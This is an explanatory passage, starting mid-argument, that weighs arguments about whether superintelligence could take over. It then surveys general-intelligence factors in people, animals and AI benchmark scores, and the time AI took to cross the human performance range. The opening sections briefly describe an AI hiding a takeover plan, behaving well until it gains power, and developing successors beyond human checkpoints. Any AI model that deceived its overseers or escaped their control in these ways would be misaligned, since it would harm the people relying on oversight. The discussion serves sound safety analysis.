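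Barak and Edelman answer that people could use AI for their own short-term decisions and gain the same 1%. A head of government with excellent AI advisers would then be a match for an AI with ambitions. This is another team of humans and machines, with the same weak point. It works as long as the advisers have no ambitions of their own, or the head of government can tell when their advice serves somebody else's ambitions.

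### Who hands over the means

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) focuses on what a mind can act through rather than on the mind itself. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, calls the mind the central system and the things it acts through, such as weapons, laboratories or speech, the peripheral systems. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he used the Soviet security apparatus to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that Stalin could not have done this in Switzerland with the same brain.

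He also argues that even a brilliant plan may need things that take time to make, such as billions of doses of a virus, and that people can use this time to stop it. This applies the criticism of thinkism to a takeover. But a machine could hide its plan while it waits, and people can't stop a plan they haven't noticed. Limiting the peripheral systems is also harder than it sounds. Sotos counts words among them, so any machine that talks to people already has one.

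Sotos tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. If *N* people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of doing it in any given year, the median time until it happens is

ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)) years.

For 3,000 biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance a year, this gives a median of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist would shorten it by 28 days. People who fear superintelligence expect it to be more dangerous than that. If its chance were 5% a year, which Sotos also considers, the median would drop to about 13 years. He replies that 50,000 more such biologists would be equally dangerous and are likely to exist sooner. That may be a good reason to guard laboratories first, but the superintelligence would still matter.

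Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, in the ordinary course of business, an AI system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible breaks traffic laws or steals, its owners will switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory. Such tests would catch a machine that is foolish or takes orders too literally, but they might not catch one that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", and note that people can inspect a machine's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe present methods are good enough to detect it.

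Competition could also lead people to hand over access too early, as Vinge warned. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many industries have raced to cut corners on safety and that regulation ended those races. In self-driving cars, the companies with the worst safety records also did badly in the market. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Armed forces have strong reasons to connect capable systems to dangerous equipment, and they have no regulator above them.

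Both sides expect capabilities to keep growing, and neither thinks a mind with no means of acting could harm anyone. They disagree about whether people will still contribute something to a team with much more capable machines, and whether people will refuse to give such machines access even when granting it is profitable. The answers depend as much on people as on machines, so a machine's rank in cognitive capacity doesn't settle either question.

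Narayanan has since said where his own argument could fail. In 2025, he and Kapoor wrote in their guide that self-improving AI would not change their conclusions, because many limits on a system's power lie outside it and a better design can't remove them. In September 2026, in a note about how much of its AI research Anthropic was delegating to its own models, Narayanan still held that self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence. He argued that people can remain in control without checking every task, provided the whole process has enough points where they can step in. But he thought this control could break down if AI systems developed their successors in a closed loop with no such points, and he recommended that regulators concentrate on this kind of process.

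## How much one number captures about humans, animals and AI models

The choice of weights matters less to a ranking of minds when those that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Psychologists have measured this tendency in people for over a century, biologists in other animals for a few decades, and computer scientists in AI models since about 2023.

### How g comes out of test scores

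In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics, and tested how well the children could tell musical notes apart. He calculated the correlations between these scores. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were all positive, and later researchers found the same with almost every set of mental tests. Spearman explained this by proposing that scores on each test depend on a general factor, *g*, and on something specific to that test.

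Suppose a group of people takes four tests, and the scores correlate like this:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.42 |

In Spearman's model, each test has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on *g*. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, cancels the other two loadings and leaves the square of vocabulary's loading. The result is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so vocabulary's loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory.

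Replacing puzzles with memory gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, which is again 0.81. If the two results differed by more than chance would explain, the one-factor model would fail the check, and psychologists would add other factors, such as verbal or spatial ability.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance, the spread in its scores, that *g* accounts for. In this example *g* accounts for 81% of the variance in vocabulary but only 36% in memory, and the average over the four tests is 57.5%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure for real tests is typically 40 to 60%. It also reports that when researchers extract *g* from two quite different sets of tests, the two versions correlate at more than 0.95, and that *g* predicts people's education and job performance well. So *g* isn't an accident of which questions the testers chose.

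Many studies use a close relative of this method, principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If *n* tests all correlate at *r*, this first component captures

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

of the variance. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%. Ten unrelated tests give 10% and four unrelated tests give 25%, so the percentage means little unless one also knows the number of tests.

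A number that captures 55% of the variance still leaves a lot out. As in the earlier calculation with ten abilities, one person has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating another at all ten tests, so one person is better at all ten in only two of every eleven pairs.

### One factor without one cause

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations behind *g* can arise even if people have no single general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small processes, and how well one works is unrelated to how well the others do. Each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250, half of what each test uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Spearman's model would fit these scores very well, with a strong general factor, although no single process is used in every test.

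In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Suppose the final level of each of these two abilities equals its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the final level of the other. Even if the two limits are uncorrelated, the abilities will correlate at 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55.

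*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains that factor analysis can show that a common cause would produce the observed pattern, but can't rule out other explanations. One can still use *g* as shorthand for the correlations and rank people roughly by it, but this isn't enough to predict what would happen if someone had far more *g* than any human. If *g* is a single quantity, like an engine's power, one can imagine a mind with much more of it. In Thomson's model, however, a high *g* means that many separate processes work well, so making a mind much better would mean improving them one by one or adding new ones.

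*g* also reveals little about the staircase because it summarises *differences* among the people who took the tests. If they all speak a language equally well, language doesn't make their scores differ, so it contributes nothing to *g*, however much it adds to what they can do. The abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees may be the ones that nearly all humans share, so researchers have to test different species to compare them.

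### Apes, ravens and a chimpanzee called Ayumu

Critics of a single scale often cite Herrmann and colleagues' 2007 comparison of apes with small children. On the physical tasks, the 105 children and the 106 chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the 32 orangutans got about 59%. On the social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74%, while the chimpanzees and orangutans got between 33% and 36%.

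These results cast more doubt on the spacing of the steps than on their order. The children matched or outscored both ape species in each category, so no weighting of the two scores ranks either ape species above the children. But the gap between children and chimpanzees is zero on one kind of task and nearly 40 percentage points on the other, so the height of the step depends entirely on how the two scores are weighted. The social gap may be partly due to the method. The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the children dealt with adults of their own species, while the apes had to deal with humans.

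In a much broader study in 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested the self-control of 567 animals from 36 species, from sparrows to elephants. In one task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In the other, the experimenter hid food in the same place several times and then moved it somewhere else in full view. Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to the body.

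That looks like a staircase with brain volume as its height, but self-control is only one ability. Two years later, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube task to three species of the crow family. Ravens did about as well as chimpanzees, though their brains weigh roughly 15 grams against nearly 400, so ranking them by brain size would have placed them far too low. Bird brains pack neurons much more densely than ape brains, so neuron count may be a better guide than volume.

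Other researchers have looked for a general factor across species. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined laboratory results for many kinds of apes, monkeys and lemurs. Some groups did better than others across the whole range of tasks, with the great apes at the top, and there was little sign that any group excelled only at one kind of task. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and social learning in 62 primate species, correcting for how much each species had been studied. One factor accounted for about 65% of the variance. These two studies are the best evidence for the staircase, but both include only primates. The second also depends on what observers thought worth reporting.

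*The Evolution of General Intelligence*, a 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues, distinguishes a general factor across species, which would help to rank mice against monkeys, from a general factor within one species, which only ranks mice against other mice. Burkart and colleagues found reasonable evidence for a factor within some species, mainly rodents and primates, but thought that researchers still had to rule out other explanations. For example, a calm, hungry mouse will do better on any test that rewards it with food, whatever its intelligence.

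Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues were more sceptical in 2020. They collected 555 correlations between cognitive tests within animal species, which averaged only 0.185. By the formula above, five tests that correlate at 0.185 give a first component with 35% of the variance, compared with 20% for five unrelated tests. The evidence conflicts even for chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 2010 when they analysed how individual chimpanzees differed on their tasks, but William Hopkins and colleagues found one in 2014 with a similar set of tasks.

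The most famous challenge to the ranking of species comes from a memory test. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University who had learned the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, and the task was to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and university students both got about 80% right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

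Ayumu had practised for a long time, however, and the students hadn't. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who did better than Ayumu. So the experiment is no longer evidence that a chimpanzee has a better memory of this kind than people do. These results show that a difference in practice can easily be mistaken for a difference between species, and the same mistake is equally possible on tests where the animals do badly.

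Among primates, a rough order with humans and the other great apes at the top fits most of the evidence. The order is much less secure when the comparison includes animals with very different brains and ways of life. Ravens don't fit a scale based on brain size, and the squirrel in Kelly's example remembers more hiding places than any person could. These cases don't put squirrels above humans in general, but they make it doubtful that ravens have a definite position between chickens and apes.

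### The strongest general factor yet

Language models show the same pattern as people, but more strongly. To measure it, researchers tabulate each model's score on each benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI, and analyse the scores as if the models were people taking tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) use scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, while Krakauer took scores from developers' reports and outside testers.

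| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The highest figure comes from the smallest sample and the fewest tests, but all the figures are above the 40 to 60% typical of people. An earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog*, by researchers who design AI tests, treats conflicting results like these as a sign that the sets of tests don't cover enough kinds of ability.

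In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79. If ten benchmarks all correlated at 0.8 and scores followed a bell curve, one model would beat the other on all ten in about 46% of randomly chosen pairs. For people taking ten tests that correlate at 0.5, the figure is 18%. A single ranking therefore describes AI models considerably better than it describes people, but in more than half of pairs, the generally weaker model would still win on at least one benchmark.

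Part of this agreement arises because the models were released at different times. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, so a sample that covers many years will show strong correlations even between abilities that have little to do with each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more for this reason when their models span a wide range of release dates.

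Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. After a similar adjustment by Zhu, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 points. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A common factor remains after each of these adjustments. But they can't remove everything that models might share for uninteresting reasons, because one model may have cost a hundred times as much to train as another released on the same day.

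Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has begun to capture less of the variation among models. On four benchmarks it captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before they answer. He acknowledges that the second figure rests on four models, far too few to establish a trend. Zhu's scores, from July 2026, cover many more of these later models, and one factor still dominates them.

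### A scale with a unit, for models

If one number captures so much, it makes sense to calculate it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to combine many benchmarks into one scale even when no model has taken all of them. This is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

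*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula is essentially the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent, except that every benchmark has its own slope. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 150.

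A benchmark's slope strongly affects how large a model's improvement appears. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 145 to 150 on the index should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI would think the model had improved much more than someone who looked only at WeirdML.

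Unlike Urban's staircase, the ECI makes predictions that can turn out wrong. Its formula would fit badly if a model's score on one benchmark didn't help predict its score on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the formula fits well. Epoch AI found that model rankings on two benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.68 even when the benchmarks belong to different categories, such as mathematics and coding, only slightly below the 0.79 within a category.

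It is more doubtful that the ECI has equal intervals. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. For example, by Epoch AI's own account, a gain of 5 points when the index came out roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. On that basis, the 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 represents four doublings, a sixteenfold increase. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential progress in task length, and the scores alone don't show which scale measures intelligence.

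The index also depends on which benchmarks are used. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore describes separate figures for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with 160 overall, but less well on the others.

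### What is left after the first factor

When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on its own collection of benchmarks from 2023 and later, the first component captured only about half the variance. These benchmarks are more varied than those in most other studies and include playing a factory-building game and understanding videos. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

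Zhu tested whether the variation that one number misses helps to predict benchmark scores. He removed one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variance, and a three-factor model accounted for 81%. The improvement was real but small, and it disappeared when he used a different family of statistical methods that fitted the data less well.

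Other abilities may be missing because few benchmarks measure them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests creativity in six domains, and one factor captures 81.5% of the variance among 83 models. The factor still captures 76.8% after controlling for the models' differences in abstract reasoning, which should have removed most of it if it were simply the familiar general factor. Creativity may therefore be partly separate from reasoning in these models, or the reasoning measure may have missed much of what makes some models better than others at everything.

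Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise or lower all the scores together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Spearman and Thomson had a similar dispute about human intelligence, but in AI models the correlations may come from how a company spends its budget.

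Epoch AI considers Claudiness a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The money that developers spend on specialised training material is further evidence. The question is easier to test in AI than in human psychology, because a developer could train a model on only one kind of task and see whether unrelated abilities improve. In the deep world they should all improve, and a machine that greatly surpassed us at science would probably surpass us at persuasion too. In the contingent world, someone would have to pay to develop each ability separately.

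### Why the rankings don't join up

Suppose that one number did capture everything about AI models and that another captured everything about people. It still wouldn't follow that a model and a person could be compared. Here are invented scores for three models and three people on two tests:

| | Science questions | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 30 |
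| Person 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 75 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 90 |

The two scores have a correlation of 1 among the models and also among the people, so one number gives the whole ranking within each group, whatever weights we choose. Across all six together, the correlation is −0.71, and the ranking can depend on the weights. Model 3 ranks above Person 3 if science questions get more than 6/11 of the weight, and below if they get less.

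This can happen because a correlation depends only on how members of a group differ from the group's average. Subtracting that average removes the profile they all share, such as being good at science questions and bad at picture puzzles. A strong general factor among models therefore can't show that their shared profile resembles ours.

When comparing groups, psychologists look for measurement invariance, which means that two people with the same value on the factor should have the same expected score on every test, whichever group they belong to. Otherwise, the factor means something different in each group. In the example, no model and person meet this condition, because every model is better than every person at science questions and worse at puzzles.

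There are good reasons to expect AI models to share a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers design them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. All of them will easily learn things that people often write down, but they may struggle with things that nobody writes down because every child knows them. More text and computing power can then improve their abilities overall without much changing their relative strengths and weaknesses.

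Real tests have produced a crossing much like the one in the table. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Capable people from other fields get about 22% right, slightly below guessing, while GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got about half. But GPT-4o solved only around one in twenty of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few coloured grids, and ordinary people solve most of them. Newer models have caught up on those puzzles, so the crossing has disappeared for that pair of tests. No general factor among the models of 2024 could have shown which of their weaknesses would last.

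### Profiles in place of totals

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), compares machines with people directly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification of human abilities, and give each a tenth of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%:

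| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The ten separate scores are more useful than their total. GPT-5 matches an educated adult in mathematics but has no lasting memory of what happens to it after training, and no weighted average of those two scores describes what it is like to work with. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a zero, the same as GPT-4.

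Each score also stops at 10, so a model that knew a hundred times as many facts as any educated adult would score no higher on knowledge than the adult. The definition can therefore show where a machine still falls short of people, but not how far it surpasses them. The ten abilities come from studies of how humans differ, and the *ADELE technical blog* reasonably suggests that AI may need different tests from humans, just as children need different tests from adults.

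GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors are better at many of these things, but their abilities are still uneven compared with ours. In late August 2026, the leading models were ahead of human specialists on written science questions, roughly level with capable generalists at long computer tasks, and behind human experts at abstract puzzles. The comparison on long computer tasks is shaky because very few people have taken those tests.

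In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each task demands instead of using total scores. Their 18 scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of a field. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. For example, in one story Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Saying where Sally will look may demand level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in working with quantities.

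A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. They measured each model's ability on a scale by how quickly its success rate fell as that demand rose, so the result doesn't depend on which other models they tested. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Its extra ability on the third scale can't make up for that, although it could if the scores were added together.

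Zhou and colleagues found that the models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while training them to reason step by step improved their logic, their work with quantities and, more surprisingly, their understanding of other minds. Size and reasoning training thus raised different parts of the ability profile, which fits the contingent world better than the deep one. The profiles also predicted success on individual questions, including those from new benchmarks, better than methods that relied on the wording of the question.

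Two of the 18 scales measure factors that make a task harder or easier without demanding more of any particular ability. One is volume. A question with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it needs no better arithmetic. A solver who gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The other is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorized the answer to a common one during training. A benchmark that mixes in such factors can change how far apart two minds appear without measuring anything new about either.

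Because these scales describe tasks, they could in principle be used on any mind that can attempt the tasks. Comparing a machine with a person on each scale would show whether the machine is at least as good in every ability on the list, without having to weight the abilities. People could answer most of the questions, but a chimpanzee couldn't read them. It would need different tasks, and someone would have to judge whether choosing between two piles of fruit, for example, makes the same demand as a question in words.

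## How wide the human range is and how fast machines cross it

Yudkowsky's line puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, with the mouse far to their left. Machines moving along it at a steady pace would spend many years below the human range and then cross it in almost no time. Machines have already crossed the human range at several tasks, so we can look up how long they took.

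### Half a century of chess

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published a series of these checks in 2020. For each task, its researchers looked for the year a machine first performed like a human beginner and the year one first rivalled or beat the best people.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program was rated about 800, typical for a beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902, higher than any human. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) could not establish when programs first beat beginners, only that they already did by 1987. It ends the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) dates the crossing for a strategy video game. AI Impacts' *Time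 for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test in which a person or program has five guesses at what a picture shows.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beats a new player, 1998 | beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
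| ImageNet | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for English draughts.

Chess programs improved at about the same rate within the human range as above it. They gained 2,102 rating points in the 49 years they took to cross the range, or about 43 a year. Over the next 14 years, the best program gained another 656 points, or about 47 a year. Programs also spent very little time below the human range, because the first complete chess program, from 1957, seems to have played like a beginner. This is the reverse of what Yudkowsky's line would suggest, which is a long climb to the village idiot and then a short one to Einstein.

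Some of these dates are uncertain. The rating of 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source. Another author puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. One could also date the end of the crossing to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though winning one match doesn't prove that a program deserves the higher rating. The crossing takes decades whichever of these dates is used.

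The StarCraft figure is the weakest. Its starting date rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The crossing also starts in one game and ends in its sequel. The professional who lost in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings.

### Who counts as the bottom, and who as the top

In an earlier piece quoted on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander used Go as evidence that machines cross the human range very fast. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. By this measure the crossing took six months, compared with 30 years or more by Grace's. Both figures are right, but Alexander measured from the weakest professional and Grace from a beginner.

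How long chess programs take to cross the human range depends on where the range starts. If programs had gained a steady 43 rating points a year, they would have needed 49 years to reach the top of the range from a beginner's 800, about 33 years from an average player's 1,500, and about 16 years from a professional's 2,200.

There is no natural place to set the bottom of the human range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that human performance at most tasks goes down to zero, since a person in a coma can do almost nothing. People perform at every level between that and the world champion's.

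For ImageNet, the bottom of the human range came from five people whom AI Impacts asked to try the test. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The choice of which tester marks the bottom makes little difference to how long the crossing took. The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, slightly higher than the worst tester's, so a crossing that starts with that tester took at most five years. No program had reached the best tester's 11% in 2012, so a crossing that starts there took less than three years.

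The top of the ImageNet range is more doubtful. It was set by the better of two people who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred pictures. That person had an error rate of 5.1%, and a program reached 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone labels pictures competitively, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after ten years of practice. Chess champions, by contrast, come from millions of players, and many of them have trained since childhood. Machines would have crossed the human range in chess much sooner if the top of that range had been set by the better of two people who had practised for a few weeks.

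Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to avoid such arbitrary choices by rating each question according to the share of the world's population who would get it right. In the simplest version, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and so on. A question that only one of the roughly eight billion people alive could answer would be just below level 10. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from groups that have taken tests, such as schoolchildren, and have a language model estimate how everyone else would do.

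This gives the human range a definite width, but the unit measures how rare an ability is, which can differ from how hard it is to acquire or build. If one person in a million speaks a small language, speaking it is a level 6 ability, even though every child who grows up in the right village learns it.

### Alexander's attempts to rescue the narrow range

Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's figures. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, he looks for a way to accept both.

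One explanation, from Grace, is that every generation has new harmful mutations, some of which affect the brain, so people will differ in ability however hard it is to design a brain. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts gives an extreme case. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as anyone else's, yet nobody thinks it would be easy to improve a machine from that level to the level of a living person. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's anatomical argument, because it shows that very similar brains can differ enormously in what they do. Alexander thought it left the main puzzle unsolved, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

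He also considers whether chess is an unfair test of brains that evolved for other things. He imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it performs only a few operations per second. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way. A bad player would then be close to the worst possible player, and good players would be the few who can use more of their brain's power.

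Alexander gave up this explanation because of self-driving cars. Driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 it seemed to him that the cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. ImageNet supports the explanation better. Programs took more than 14 years to recognise pictures as well as an untrained person, and then only three more to match a trained one. Yudkowsky's line suggests this kind of quick crossing of the human range, and here it happened in a task for which all human brains have dedicated machinery.

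Another possibility is that machines are far above the human range at some parts of a task and far below it at others, and only their average happens to fall within it. Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average falls within the human range so often.

A simple model makes this less surprising. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and everyone scores between 4 and 6 on each, so human totals run from 40 to 60. A machine starts with 0 on every skill. Every two years, its score on one skill jumps from 0 to 10, crossing the human range instantly. Its total reaches 40 after eight years and passes 60 after fourteen, so its total is in the human range for six years, even though its score on each skill is always far above or far below any person's.

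In his last explanation, Alexander drops the assumption that the human range is narrow. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gains four points a year reaches the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein after fifty, so most of its climb is within the human range. Alexander thought this fitted all the data, though he found it shocking. He also found it alarming, because if evolution covered such a great distance from chimpanzees to humans so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as adding more hydrogen makes a hydrogen bomb more powerful.

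These numbers are invented, but Alexander also tries two real measures. One is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Which step is larger again depends on the scale. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger in points (5 against 2), but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold).

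His other measure is brain volume, which he treats as a very weak proxy for intelligence. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The human range of 450 is thus nearly as wide as the gap of 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee one. This is consistent with a wide range of human intelligence, but the earlier example of ravens shows that brain size can be a very misleading measure.

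### What Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky has also claimed that the progress of AI supported his view. But in 2025, responding to a Twitter post that called the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein completely wrong, he agreed that he had "underestimated this distance" and blamed this partly on youthful idealism.

He immediately qualified the concession. He had won a bet on the question against his peers, probably the one about whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The crossing had also taken only about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He also thought that models had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. If that is right, the crossing had barely begun when he wrote, and nobody could yet say how long it would take.

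Readers then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Several had always understood the chart as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein. On that reading, the speed of recent progress is irrelevant, because a machine that takes ten years to get from the village idiot to Einstein may still have an enormous distance to go. One critic, who had called the chart an obvious mistake, decided this reading was correct and withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky told him there was no need to withdraw it. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and hadn't thought either of them was talking about the space above Einstein.

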